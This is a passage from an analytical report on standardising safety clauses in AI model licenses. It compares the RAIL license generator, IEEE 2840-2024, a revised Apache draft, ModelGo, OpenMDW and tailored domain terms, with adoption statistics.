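The Hippocratic License offers some evidence on this point because it used a published standard instead of the word "evil". The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke released it in 2019. She based it on the MIT license and added a ban on uses that violate the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The OSI said publicly that it was not an open source license and asked her to remove wording that might suggest otherwise. Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, said the license couldn't work, and the FSF also classified it as nonfree.

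In 2021, Ehmke and her colleagues released version 3 of the license, which is more detailed and lets developers add optional modules on subjects such as mass surveillance and military activities. This suits developers who disagree about those subjects, but two projects under the Hippocratic License can now forbid different things, so users can no longer tell from the license's name alone what they may do.

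### Which repairs could work for models

Each repair depended on who owned the code and what the old license already allowed:

| Repair | Example | Whose agreement it took | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a clause | BSD | The university, for its own code | Two years of discussions |
| Offering several licenses | Mozilla's triple license | Everyone who owned part of the code | 2001 to 2006 |
| Naming compatible licenses | MPL 2.0 | The license's publisher, thanks to an "or later" term | 21 months of drafting |
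| Relicensing by consent | OpenSSL | Contributors, except those whose code the project removed | 2015 to 2018 |

Deleting a clause would be the easiest way to fix a base model's license. One company usually trains the model and holds whatever rights exist in the weights, so it can waive a term for copies that people have already downloaded. For example, the developer of a model under OpenRAIL-M could announce that users may ignore the word "disparage" in the harassment clause. It couldn't add a ban this way, since existing users keep their old terms. Developers of derivatives who had written the word into their own licenses would also have to waive it for their own changes, just as each developer who had adapted the BSD clause had to delete it separately.

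A company could also offer an old model under a choice between its custom terms and a standard clause, which would let existing users switch to the standard wording. The drawback is that users could avoid a restriction by choosing the terms that lack it. If one list bans military use and the other bans medical advice, a user who wants to do only one of these could pick the list that permits it. This matters less for two versions of a harassment ban that differ only slightly.

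Naming compatible licenses could work well for licenses with safety clauses. A license could list the standard clauses its developer accepts in place of its own, so someone merging two models could use one set of clauses instead of two. This would be more reliable than the BigCode license's vague allowance for "similar" restrictions.

It would not solve the conflict between the GPL and RAIL licenses. MPL 2.0 is compatible with the GPL because people who receive the combined program may use the MPL code under the GPL alone. If a safety license allowed the same, anyone could remove its restrictions by combining the model with a GPL program and distributing the result. The FSF is very unlikely to add an exception to the GPL, given its view of the JSON license.

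An "or later" term would be the most useful feature to copy from software licenses, and it takes little effort to include at the start. If Berkeley's license banning use by the South African police had included one, the university could have published a version without the ban after apartheid ended, and everyone with an old copy could have switched to the new terms. With a standard clause, one new version could correct a drafting mistake for thousands of models and their derivatives. Like a waiver, though, an "or later" term can only loosen the terms of old models, because users may stay with the old version. Developers would also have to trust the publisher not to weaken the clause too far.

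Relicensing by consent looks least promising for derivatives. A developer who wanted to relicense the merged model with 19 ancestors might have to contact several people known only by a username. If one of them refused, she couldn't do what OpenSSL did and remove that person's work, because merging blends the parents' weights. She would have to repeat the merge without that parent, and would probably get a somewhat different model. An adapter in a separate file would be much easier to remove.

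Mistakes in a base model's license also affect everything built on it. Wheeler described a software example in 2008. Squeak's developers had spent years trying to correct early licensing mistakes in the programming system, and the delay held back programs that depended on it, such as Scratch, which teaches children to code.

Developers can avoid all of this by using a different model, much as Apache projects replaced Crockford's library. A programmer can write a new JSON library in a few weeks at most, while training a new language model can cost millions of dollars. But a developer who only needs a capable model can download one for free under the MIT or Apache 2.0 license.

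## Proposals for standard safety terms

Several groups have drafted standard license terms for AI models, but the license with the strongest industry support, OpenMDW, has no safety clauses. The proposals with safety clauses range from a menu of ready-made wording to a standard that prescribes no wording. None of them is widely used yet.

### The RAIL license generator

In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues proposed a website where developers could build a license from shared clauses. The developers they interviewed thought a template would be easier than adapting a license themselves, and mentioned other agreements that people create "by ticking boxes". The website opened in March 2024.

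A developer using the RAIL Initiative's license generator first picks one of the three license types described in *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*: OpenRAIL; Research RAIL, which allows only noncommercial research; or plain RAIL, which can add other terms about who may use the work and how. The developer then chooses whether the license covers a model, source code, an application or some combination. Finally, the generator lists 25 safety clauses, of which ten are mandatory and the other 15 are optional.

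The mandatory clauses ban discrimination, uses in law enforcement and immigration such as predicting crimes, deliberate disinformation, imitating real people without their consent, and chatbots that don't disclose what they are. They also ban automated decisions that create binding obligations, automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights without disclosure and an appeal, inferring personal information without consent, unaccredited medical advice, and "weaponry or warfare".

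Some of these choices are odd. The ban on weaponry is mandatory even though developers disagree about military use, while harassment bans, which nearly everyone supports, are optional. None of the 25 clauses mentions children, although most of the licenses in the 2024 study had a clause against exploiting or harming minors. The mandatory ban on exploiting people's "vulnerabilities" presumably covers some of that harm, but a parent or a judge would probably expect something more explicit.

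In the 14 months to May 2025, people created 308 licenses with the generator, not counting obvious tests. McDuff and colleagues found that more than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code. Research RAIL was the most popular type, so many of these licenses combine safety clauses with a ban on commercial use. The chip company AMD used the generator for its Instella language models, and the gaming company Roblox used it for Cube, a model for 3D content. Other users included a project that applies computer vision to salmon.

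The number of licenses is a poor measure of their use because one license can cover many models, and some of the 308 may never have covered anything. The generator records each license but apparently not the work it applies to.

The optional clauses were all fairly unpopular:

| Optional ban | Share of the 308 licenses |
|---|---|
| Deceiving people, including by hiding known dangers | 25% |
| Defaming, disparaging, harassing or exploiting others | 24% |
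| Breaking any law | 23% |
| Harassing, threatening or bullying people | 21% |
| Spreading personal information to harm someone | 20% |
| Making or spreading malware | 19% |
| Discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and similar services | 18% |
| Publishing machine-made content without labeling it | 18% |
| Damaging someone's reputation | 18% |
| Building military weapons or spreading nuclear weapons | 17% |
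| Academic dishonesty | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, including self-harm and drugs | 14% |
| Medical advice without human validation | 14% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, including inciting violence | 13% |

According to McDuff and colleagues, half of the users customized their choice of clauses. The other half, about 154 licenses, presumably have only the ten mandatory ones. The shares in the table add up to 277 percent, so the average license has about 2.8 optional clauses. If only half of the licenses have any, those would have five or six on average, and even the most popular optional clause would appear in only about half of them.

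This is decent evidence that developers want different things, and that many will accept a default list when a tool offers one. It isn't evidence that they like the ten mandatory clauses, because they couldn't remove them. Developers who wanted to allow military use would have had to use another tool, so they wouldn't be in the data.

McDuff and colleagues think few people chose the clauses on death and injury because it is hard to imagine a text generator causing either. Another reason could be that two of the three least popular clauses begin with almost the same words, so a developer who had picked one might well skip the other.

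### Comparing 32,768 possible lists

A developer can include or leave out each of the 15 optional clauses, so the generator can produce 2^15, or 32,768, different lists of restrictions. License proliferation in open source never approached that scale, but these lists are much easier to compare than the handful of custom policies from large AI companies because they all use clauses from the same set of 25.

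A program can store each license as a set of clause numbers. Suppose one model's license adds bans on malware and lawbreaking to the ten mandatory clauses, and another's adds bans on malware and academic dishonesty. If both licenses allow derivatives, someone who merges the models has to follow the mandatory clauses and all three bans. The program can work this out by combining the two sets, without interpreting any legal text. It can also determine that neither license is stricter, because each has a clause the other lacks.

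The harassment bans from BigScience and Meta are worded differently, so a person has to judge how far they overlap because no program can do so reliably.

Even when licenses share wording, it can be unclear whether a particular use breaks a clause. The generator's list includes "disparage", so the satirical poem about the mayor might violate these licenses, just as it might violate BigScience's.

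Some clauses also overlap. The mandatory clause on medical advice allows a system with the necessary accreditation, but the optional one bans medical advice without "external, human validation". A clinic with an accredited system that works without a doctor would comply with the mandatory clause but break the optional one. The clinic could use a program to find out that both clauses apply, but it would still have to read them.

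The comparison works only if the wording stays fixed, and it has already changed slightly. ccBT (2025), a BitTorrent project, created a license with the generator in October 2025. The license's ban on harassment omits the words "or exploit", which appear in the version McDuff and colleagues published, and its malware clause is also worded differently. A program that compared the text word for word would treat the two versions of each clause as different clauses. Each clause needs a permanent number, and a clause whose meaning changes needs a new one.

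### What the generator's template adds

Every license from the generator has a unique ID and a code for the version of the template behind it. Since the template is public, anyone can check which text the developer started from. This identifies a license reliably but is inconvenient, because two developers who choose the same clauses get different IDs, and a name such as "RAIL-AMS" shows only that the license covers an application, a model and source code. Creative Commons puts the main conditions in the name, as in "BY-NC" for attribution and noncommercial use. The generator could similarly include the numbers of the chosen optional clauses in the name.

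The template also deals with two of the legal problems in "Who can enforce a safety clause". It makes the copyright permission conditional on following the use restrictions, which gives the developer a better argument that breaking them is infringement. If a court finds that there is no copyright to license, the restrictions are meant to apply as a contract. The license takes effect when someone accepts it or merely accesses the work, but US courts are reluctant to bind people who never saw the terms, which weakens this fallback.

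An OpenRAIL allows derivatives and passes its restrictions on to later users, but ccBT, a file-sharing project, chose a plain RAIL that forbids sharing the work or making any derivatives. Its license has all ten mandatory clauses and 14 of the optional ones, including bans on medical advice and military surveillance. Most of these clauses probably do the project no harm, but they give its users a lot of irrelevant text to read.

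The project also uses version 2 of the GPL. The ccBT documentation describes the RAIL terms as adding use restrictions to the GPL, which bans added restrictions. It states that readers may use, modify and share the software for any purpose, then that some uses are prohibited. The project's owners may be free to license their own code on any terms, but users can't tell which terms to follow. Ready-made clauses evidently don't stop people from combining them with an incompatible license, and the generator would be more useful if it warned them about this.

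Developers can also copy an existing license instead of generating one. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* explains that anyone may reuse or modify the text of BigCode's OpenRAIL license. The RAIL Initiative recommends that developers consult a legal expert before changing the use restrictions in its licenses. This is good advice, but developers who can afford a legal expert are also the most likely to want their own wording.

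### IEEE 2840-2024

The engineering association IEEE standardized the parts of a responsible AI license rather than its wording. According to the AI Standards Hub, the first draft of IEEE's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) dates to September 2019, and IEEE published the standard in November 2024.

According to a summary of the standard by IEEE (2025), a license can apply to an application, a model, source code or a combination of these. To conform, it must include "required clauses", whose nature the standard defines, and the developer may add others. The clauses concern the technology's capabilities, the consequences of its use and where people apply it. The standard also specifies how the developer defines a statement on derivative works. It recommends that the license have "RAIL" in its name, followed by letters indicating what the license covers.

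The project's scope rules out requiring "any specific legal text or clauses", so a required clause is best understood as a required kind of clause. Two licenses could presumably both conform even if one used BigScience's wording on harassment and the other used Meta's. A lawyer would know which parts to look for in each, but she and anyone merging models released under the two licenses would still have to read and compare them.

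This flexibility probably made it easier for the people who wrote the standard to agree, but it leaves developers with most of the work of writing a license. A developer who needs a license quickly needs text to copy, and the IEEE standard is a 19-page document, sold for about €56, on how to write a license.

McDuff and colleagues hope that the standard will make safety clauses more coherent and easier to track. There is little sign of this so far, since no developer seems to claim that its license conforms. ccBT's license is a fair test because the project generated it almost a year after the standard came out. The name "RAIL-AMS" follows the letter order that IEEE recommends, but the RAIL Initiative already had its own naming convention for these licenses in 2022, and the license text never mentions IEEE. Some developers may follow the standard without saying so, but then their users miss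 the main benefit, which is being able to recognize a conforming license.

The standard would be more useful together with the generator. If IEEE or the RAIL Initiative confirmed that the generator's template conforms to the standard, every license made from that template could cite "IEEE 2840-2024" and the clause numbers, and nobody would have to buy the standard to comply.

### A revised Apache license with Meta's policy attached

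In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Chae and colleagues rewrote the license that developers already use most, Apache 2.0, for models and attached an acceptable use policy.

Most of their changes replace software terms with model terms. The license covers a "Model" and its "Output" instead of a "Work" in source or object form. The permission extends beyond copyright and patents to the developer's "intellectual property or other rights", which is sensible given the doubts about whether copyright covers model weights. A new section clarifies that the license gives no rights in the training data.

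The use policy is in a new section 10, which applies "notwithstanding" the sections of Apache 2.0 that conflict with it. Everyone who uses the model, a derivative or the output must obey the law and follow the policy. If someone is "found to be in material breach", the developer may end the license immediately, and the person must stop using and sharing the model. The draft doesn't specify who makes that finding.

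For the policy itself, Chae and colleagues adopted Meta's policy for Llama 4 because they think it fits current industry standards. This saved them from writing another list, and many developers already know Meta's rules. But the shared clause then relies on wording that one company wrote for its own models and can revise at any time. If Meta did so, developers who had adopted the attached copy would have a policy that looks like Meta's current one but differs from it.

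The draft sets every term, including the list of forbidden uses, and has no optional clauses. A developer could replace the use policy, which is a separate exhibit, but then readers could no longer know from the license's name what it forbids. Chae and colleagues call for standard templates for use policies, which could solve this problem if each template had its own name and version.

Derivatives include fine-tuned, adapted and merged models, and anyone who shares one has to pass on a copy of the license. The draft also replaces Apache's file of notices with the model card, where developers of derivatives must state that they changed the model. BigCode's license similarly requires people who share a modified model to provide a model card at least as good as the original.

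The draft has two problems that need fixing before anyone uses it. It still defines "License" as sections 1 through 9, as the original Apache text does, but the use policy is in section 10. Read literally, this means that the permission in section 2 doesn't depend on the policy, and that a person who passes on "a copy of this License" can leave the policy out. A court might well disregard such an obvious slip, but a clause whose purpose is to survive copying shouldn't depend on that. Changing "9" to "10" in the definition would fix it.

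The naming rule is harder to fix. Anyone who uses the model or its output to create or improve another model, and then distributes the result, must put the original model's name at the beginning of the new name. Like Meta's similar rule for Llama, this causes problems when many developers have such a rule. Someone who merged four models would have to begin the new name with four names, and a model derived from that merge would need a fifth. The rule credits developers and has nothing to do with safety, so the simplest solution is to drop it.

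The draft is less clear about distillation, because its definition of a derivative doesn't mention models trained only on another model's output. The naming rule covers these models, and anyone who trains one must follow the use policy because they are using the output. But the draft doesn't clearly require them to impose the policy on people who use the new model, so the restrictions might not apply to a distilled copy.

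The draft has no short name or version number, and no developer seems to have adopted it. Its title is "Apache License 2.0: Proposed Open-Weight Model Revision", which many people would probably shorten to "Apache 2.0" in the license field on Hugging Face. Users of their models would then reasonably assume that no uses are forbidden. A license with safety clauses needs a name that can't be confused with that of a permissive license.

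Chae and colleagues also propose a standard "safety card" to go with the license. It has fields for a model's base models, how its developer merged them, any models whose output she trained it on, and whether the license, use policy and card agree with each other. Developers could use the card with any license. It might have helped the developer of the merged model with 19 ancestors more than another license would have, because she first had to know which terms she had inherited.

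### The ModelGo licenses

Duan and colleagues, who built the ModelGo tool for tracing licenses, also wrote a family of licenses with the same name. The documentation for *ModelGo* describes five options, similar to those of Creative Commons. The attribution option, for instance, requires people who share the model or a modified version to credit the developer and keep the original license. The National University of Singapore's page *ModelGo License* describes a "stringent" group for developers who want to ban commercial use or the sharing of derivatives. These licenses also require credit when someone publishes the model's output as a dataset.

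The text behind each option is fixed, and the developer chooses the combination. The resulting license has a short name with a version, such as MG-BY-2.0, which is better than the generator's long IDs because a reader can tell the main terms and the edition at a glance. The instructions are also good because they ask developers to put the license file in the model's folder on Hugging Face and to paste a notice into the model card. Most people who label a model MIT do only the equivalent of pasting the notice.

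The ModelGo licenses, like the draft by Chae and colleagues, use vocabulary that fits models. For example, NUS's *ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License Version 2.0* (2025) separates the model from "Complementary Materials", such as training scripts and manuals. People agree to its terms by exercising the rights it grants. Anyone who doesn't agree gets no rights, but this helps only if copyright protects the weights.

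The options for credit, commercial use and derivatives don't restrict harmful uses. The two most permissive licenses can't restrict them and still get the Open Source Initiative approval their developers want. *ModelGo Zero License, Version 2.0*, submitted to the initiative in February 2025, emphasizes that the license doesn't discriminate against any group or field of use. A third resubmission, *ModelGo Zero License (MG0-2.0) AND ModelGo Attribution License (MG-BY-2.0)*, was still under review in May 2026.

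According to the submissions, most models on Hugging Face lack a proper license, and developers choose mainly between software licenses, OpenRAILs and proprietary terms. This is true, but the ModelGo licenses add another family to choose from. It isn't clear how many models use them, and if few do, they have so far not reduced the confusion.

The naming scheme is still worth copying for safety clauses. A few letters could stand for a fixed ban on weapons development or on unsupervised medical advice, just as "NC" stands for a ban on commercial use.

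### OpenMDW

OpenMDW is a permissive license for machine learning models. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large open source projects, introduced it in 2025 together with the PyTorch Foundation. It covers whatever "Model Materials" a developer chooses to release, which can include the weights, code, documentation and training data. A developer therefore doesn't need separate licenses for the code and the weights.

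The OpenMDW license has a fixed text with no optional clauses, and its name includes the version, as in "OpenMDW-1.1". It gives people broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the materials, and it explicitly addresses the model's output. It has no safety clauses to pass on, so a developer of a derivative presumably has to do little more than keep the notices, as with other permissive licenses.

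Version 1.1 came out on May 28, 2026. The same day, NVIDIA announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. Together they cover AI agents, robotics, simulation and quantum computing.

In August, OpenMDW (2026) published a census of models under the license. It counted 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers, in 36 fields from surgery to weather forecasting. NVIDIA published 30 of the 48. The other 11 publisher groups include Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity language models to version 1.1 of the license, and Poolside, which used it for its Laguna 2.1 coding models.

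The census comes from the people who promote the license, but they seem to have counted carefully. They included a model only if they could tie its weights to the license. They left out copies and compressed versions that other people had uploaded, since one model can appear in many formats, and they did not treat NVIDIA's announcement about future models as a reason to count its older ones. Even a single standard license with no options can be mislabeled. The metadata for OpenSeek-Small-v1, from the Chinese institute BAAI, at times listed a different license from the one in its license file.

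These rules make it hard to compare OpenMDW with other licenses. Most counts of the hundreds of thousands of licensed models on Hugging Face include every copy and conversion, so they aren't comparable to OpenMDW's 48 groups of releases. The 308 licenses from the RAIL generator aren't comparable either, because some of them may not cover any published work.

### What OpenMDW's spread shows about demand

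The census is reasonable evidence that some developers want a uniform license. Arcee said it valued having one license for the different materials in a release. NVIDIA's decision is stronger evidence, because the company chose someone else's license for four of its model families even though it already had an open license of its own. Chae and colleagues found NVIDIA's own license on ten of the 500 most popular models in January 2026.

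Uniformity can't fully explain why some developers chose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0, which is already uniform, familiar and permissive. They presumably also wanted wording that fits models. That is encouraging for anyone drafting a safety clause, since it suggests that developers will leave a familiar license for one that suits their work better.

The adoption of OpenMDW is much weaker evidence about demand for safety terms. Chae and colleagues classed NVIDIA's own license as permissive, so its switch to OpenMDW doesn't show that the company gave up a list of forbidden uses for uniformity. The census doesn't report what license each developer used before. If many had dropped safety clauses to adopt OpenMDW, that would suggest they thought the clauses weren't worth the trouble, but the switch would show nothing about safety clauses if they had all come from Apache or MIT.

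Developers can also agree more easily on a license that forbids almost nothing. Two developers who disagree about military work can both use OpenMDW, because using it doesn't require them to take a position. A standard license with safety clauses has to either settle the disagreement, as the RAIL generator does by making its ban on weaponry mandatory, or let developers opt out. Nobody has tried a fair test, which would need a safety license with the same support from the Linux Foundation and a company as large as NVIDIA.

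Public bodies encourage both licenses with safety clauses and licenses without them. PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage", according to McDuff and colleagues. But RAIL licenses don't meet the licensing requirement of the Digital Public Goods Standard, which sets criteria for open technology that serves the public, because the Open Source Initiative hasn't approved them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which explains this requirement, still calls RAIL licenses a useful early attempt to put ethical commitments into licenses, as long as other forms of oversight accompany them. A developer who wants her model recognized as a digital public good therefore has a reason to leave safety clauses out, even if she and the people awarding the recognition both want to prevent misuse.

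OpenMDW could still help people who want safety clauses, because its definitions of a model and its materials are useful whatever a license forbids. A separate safety license could borrow them if the Linux Foundation agreed. Publishing a use policy alongside OpenMDW probably wouldn't work, for the same reason it doesn't work well alongside Apache 2.0.

### Shared lists of hazards

A standard clause could take some of its definitions of harm from existing sources. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to prompts about a fixed set of hazards. The AIR 2024 taxonomy classifies the risks that researchers found in government regulations and AI companies' policies. A license could cite either one by name and version for a common definition of a term such as "hate speech". The Hippocratic License used the Universal Declaration of Human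 Rights in much the same way.

If a license and a safety benchmark defined "hate speech" the same way, a company could use the benchmark to check whether a model's safeguards cover what its license forbids. Currently, the safeguards often don't, as Henderson and Lemley found in the case of professional advice. Developers filling in the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would state whether their use policy matches the risks on the card, which would be easier to judge if the policy and the card used the same terms.

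However, a benchmark assesses a model's replies, while a license restricts what people do. A test may count an explanation of how a poison works as hazardous no matter who asked for it, but a license should probably let a toxicologist ask. A man who sends his former wife a thousand polite messages is harassing her, even if a benchmark would rate each message as harmless. A license would therefore also need to cover the user's purpose, the effect on other people and any exceptions.

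The US standards agency NIST has a list of generative AI risks that would need a lot of adapting to become license terms. Chae and colleagues used its 12 categories to search model cards. Some categories, such as privacy, abusive content and information security, translate easily into bans. Others don't describe a use. "Confabulation", for example, means that a model makes things up, and a developer can't sensibly forbid users to receive a wrong answer. Environmental impact would also be hard to turn into a rule for users.

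The list also has no separate category for several subjects that licenses often restrict, including medical advice and automated legal decisions. In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues started from existing clauses and then turned to published frameworks, including one from NIST. That order is probably right for drafting too, because existing clauses show what developers have wanted to forbid.

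AIR 2024 looks like a better source than a benchmark for this purpose because it draws partly on company policies, which already describe forbidden conduct. But a clause would have to refer to a fixed version of any outside list. Otherwise, the list's publisher could change what thousands of people may do with models they have already downloaded. The fixed version would slowly go out of date, and replacing it would require an "or later" term or a new license.

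Shared lists would help least with military use. NIST's weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could use it to define a narrow ban that most of them would accept, but a logistics firm still wouldn't know whether it may schedule deliveries for an army.

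## Where tailored terms do better than standard ones

Tailored safety clauses are most useful for models that can cause harm in ways most others can't, for example by moving a surgical instrument or helping someone design a virus. Developers lose little by sharing wording for harms that nearly any chatbot could contribute to, such as harassment. It is difficult to let developers add the terms their own models need without going back to dozens of texts that can't easily be compared.

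### Four developers on changing a license

For their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues interviewed four AI researchers and software developers for half an hour each. The four had an average of 18 years of experience, and all had recently released a project under a responsible AI license. The projects included language and code models as well as software for robotics and computer vision.

A roboticist wanted terms against physically harming people or destroying property, which other licenses lacked. Another developer said that existing open source licenses "didn't perfectly match our mission". A researcher and entrepreneur said that adapting a license was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. The fourth had avoided modifying a license because people struggle to tell licenses apart.

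Only the roboticist described a specific harm that existing terms missed. The entrepreneur mainly needed ready-made text, and the fourth developer's answer is a reason not to tailor terms at all. Four interviews can show that these concerns exist but not how common they are. The sample also leaves out everyone who chose MIT or Apache 2.0, including people who considered a safety clause and gave up.

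McDuff and colleagues (2025) studied 308 licenses from the RAIL generator and found that people chose the most restrictions when they licensed models and the fewest when they licensed source code. This suggests that a suitable list of restrictions depends partly on what the developer is releasing.

### A ban on heavy machinery

Tailoring terms by domain makes the most sense when a general clause forbids what a model is meant to do. Meta's policy for Llama 2 bans uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, imagines a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Because the policy doesn't define heavy machinery, Meta could plausibly claim that the company had violated the policy.

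A clause against operating heavy machinery is sensible for a chatbot such as Llama 2, which should not operate a crane by itself. A developer of robot models needs different terms, such as a duty to test the model on each type of machine or to keep a person within reach of the stop button.

Other domain-specific clauses add little. Eleven Labs, whose models generate speech, forbids users from tricking others into revealing information such as passwords. Klyman suggests the company may have worried about scams that use cloned voices, but a general ban on fraud would cover nearly all of these. Special needs may also be rarer than developers think, since the Open Source Initiative's committee put only three of 58 licenses in its special-purpose group.

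Where a field does need its own terms, a domain supplement could provide them in a named text that adds to a common core of clauses. But a supplement for robots wouldn't help if the core already banned heavy machinery, because the core's ban would still apply. The core should therefore contain only bans that make sense for every kind of model, or state which clauses a supplement may replace.

### Limits that depend on the model

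Some restrictions depend on how well a model works. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation system that gets many words wrong, which may be fine for casual use but dangerous for medical or legal documents. A standard clause can't list such weaknesses in advance, but it can refer to a document that lists them.

NVIDIA (2025) does something similar in its Open Model License. The company can label a model a "Special-Purpose Model", meaning it is good only at a narrow set of tasks, and describe its limits in the documentation. This lets many models share one license. But the license only says people "should not" use such a model for other purposes, and it makes users responsible for reading the documentation. A safety clause would need to make the most important limits conditions of the license.

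More capable models may also need stricter terms. Chae and colleagues suggest requirements that increase with a model's training compute, benchmark results or scale of deployment. The Allen Institute's ImpACT licenses already have three risk levels. According to McDuff and colleagues, the medium and high levels add conditions on distribution, and the high level also adds conditions on derivatives.

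Risk levels like these can use standard wording, because each level can have a fixed text. But someone still has to choose the level. A developer who wants more users has a reason to choose a low one, and a fine-tuned model may become more dangerous than the original model while keeping the same license.

### Laws in different countries

Differences in national law seem like an obvious reason to tailor license terms. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek forbid content that subverts state power or undermines national unity, following official Chinese safety requirements. Few developers elsewhere would accept a worldwide standard that included those prohibitions.

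But the Chinese requirements apply to companies that provide AI services, and both policies were terms of service. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro weights under the MIT license, which has no such clause. For open-weight models, a requirement to obey applicable law can cover many national differences without listing them. This doesn't solve every problem, because the developer, the user and the person harmed may live in three countries with different laws.

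A national supplement is more useful when a law prescribes what a license must contain. Under California law, for example, developers must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A standard supplement could meet that requirement for every developer the law covers.

### What thirty developers forbid

Developers also disagree about values, so a standard they all accept might forbid very little. Klyman compared the acceptable use policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and identified 127 distinct restrictions. Twelve of the developers had released the weights of their main models.

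| Subject of the restriction | Policies that include it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Breaking the law | 30 |
| False or misleading information | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Only the ban on breaking the law appears in every policy, and a standard containing only that ban would add almost nothing to Kimi K3's license. A standard covering every subject found in at least two-thirds of the policies would add the next five most common subjects, but not weapons. That standard could make the industry look united on safety while leaving out some of the worst harms.

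The counts probably understate how much developers agree. A company that never mentions children in its policy is unlikely to object to a ban on exploiting them. Some smaller companies have short policies and may not have thought of everything. Klyman also counted only explicit restrictions, so a policy that bans illegal weapons only through a general clause against lawbreaking doesn't appear in the row for weapons.

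Developers do disagree about military work, however, and even a single company can change its position. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its policy. Named optional modules suit this kind of disagreement. One module could ban weapons development and another all military use, while developers who accept military customers would include neither. A ban on helping people make biological or chemical weapons could go in the core, because a developer can support its country's army and still accept that ban.

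### Correcting a standard clause

A mistake in a standard clause affects everyone who copies it. Klyman warns that developers who reuse other organizations' policies are less likely to consider each provision carefully. Bans on content about illegal drugs, for instance, may prevent social services from using a model to help drug users avoid overdoses and infections. If such a ban became part of a standard core, these services would have trouble finding a model they could use.

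A standard written too early could also leave out clauses that developers will need later. Few users of the RAIL generator chose the optional clauses on injury or warfare, so a committee that kept only the most popular clauses would have removed them. But McDuff and colleagues expect these clauses to become more common as robotics grows.

Publishing numbered versions makes it easier to fix mistakes. An earlier version of NVIDIA's license ended all of a user's rights if the user bypassed any safety guardrail in the model. The October 2025 version makes an exception for users who substitute a "substantially similar" guardrail that suits their use. A hospital could now replace a filter that blocks descriptions of wounds with one designed for medical staff.

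Making old terms stricter is harder, because people who already have a model can usually keep using it under the old license. NVIDIA partly avoids this by reserving the right to update its license for legal or regulatory reasons, after which users must comply or stop using the model. A standard clause could include this term, but companies might hesitate to build products on a model if an outside body could change the rules for any reason. Limiting updates to legal or regulatory reasons, as NVIDIA does, seems like a reasonable compromise.

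### Three licenses from one worksheet

Modules can bring fragmentation back if people are free to rewrite them. For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues helped three disability organizations write licenses for datasets of 400 photos each. The organizations wanted AI image generators to portray their members better but feared that people would misuse the photos. After a 90-minute webinar on licensing, each organization worked through the same worksheet with a researcher, choosing a Creative Commons license and then adding its own terms.

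All three chose the same share-alike license, CC BY-SA, and then made it into three different ones:

- A Kenyan organization for people with visual impairments, many of whose members are children, banned remixing and modification. Its project lead said the choices reflected children's rights and Kenya's data protection law.
- Another organization allowed most uses but banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and identifying the people in the photos.
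- An organization for people with dwarfism banned use by news media and for-profit companies, and named the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries in particular. Companies had asked it before for material to market treatments for dwarfism, and it had always refused.

The ban on pharmaceutical use is a good example of what tailoring can do. It came from the organization's own experience, and no general list of AI harms would include pharmaceutical use. The worksheet's ready-made restrictions didn't include it either, so if the organization had been limited to those, it couldn't have banned a use it had opposed for years.

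The same freedom let the organizations contradict the license they started from. CC BY-SA allows people to adapt a work and use it commercially, yet one organization banned modification and another banned for-profit use. Someone who sees only the label "CC BY-SA" would misunderstand both licenses. The Kenyan license permits AI training but forbids modification, so even someone who reads it in full might not know whether it allows cropping the photos before training a model.

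This small study by Choksi and colleagues covered datasets rather than models. Participants still worried about how to monitor and enforce their terms, and they needed concrete examples and a facilitator to understand some of the choices. But the study shows that a common starting point isn't enough to keep licenses comparable. Custom terms need to be in a separate, clearly marked section, and the license's name should show that they exist.

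### Comparing twenty licenses

If 20 developers each wrote their own license, someone who wanted to know how every license fits with every other would have to check 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). The seven licenses that McDuff and colleagues studied had 77 clauses, an average of 11 each. Two licenses of that length have 121 pairs of clauses between them, so checking all 190 pairs of licenses clause by clause would take 22,990 comparisons.

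If the 20 developers instead choose from one set of 25 clauses, they only have to check 300 pairs of clauses for overlaps and contradictions. A program can then compare any two licenses by their module lists. The advantage grows with the number of licenses. The 308 licenses from the RAIL generator form 47,278 pairs, but the same 300 clause comparisons would cover them all if the wording never changed.

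| How 20 developers write their licenses | Different clauses | Clause comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Each writes 11 clauses of its own | 220 | 22,990 |
| All choose from 25 shared clauses | 25 | 300 |
| All use the shared clauses, and each adds one of its own | 45 | 990 |
| All use the shared clauses, in an old and a new version | 50 | 1,225 |

One custom clause per license more than triples the work, and keeping two versions of every clause in use roughly quadruples it. Both still take far less work than 20 bespoke licenses. This is a good reason to allow custom clauses but discourage unnecessary ones, and to encourage developers to move to new versions.

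Most people have less to do than these numbers suggest. A lawyer can quickly see that a ban on malware is unrelated to one on medical advice, and a developer who merges two models has only one pair of licenses to check. Companies that host many models come closer to the full number. Klyman notes that Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and that Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the 127 restrictions, even when a restriction missing from both policies counted as agreement. Amazon would have to either enforce several quite different policies or apply the strictest rule on each subject to every model, which would deny its customers uses that some developers allow.

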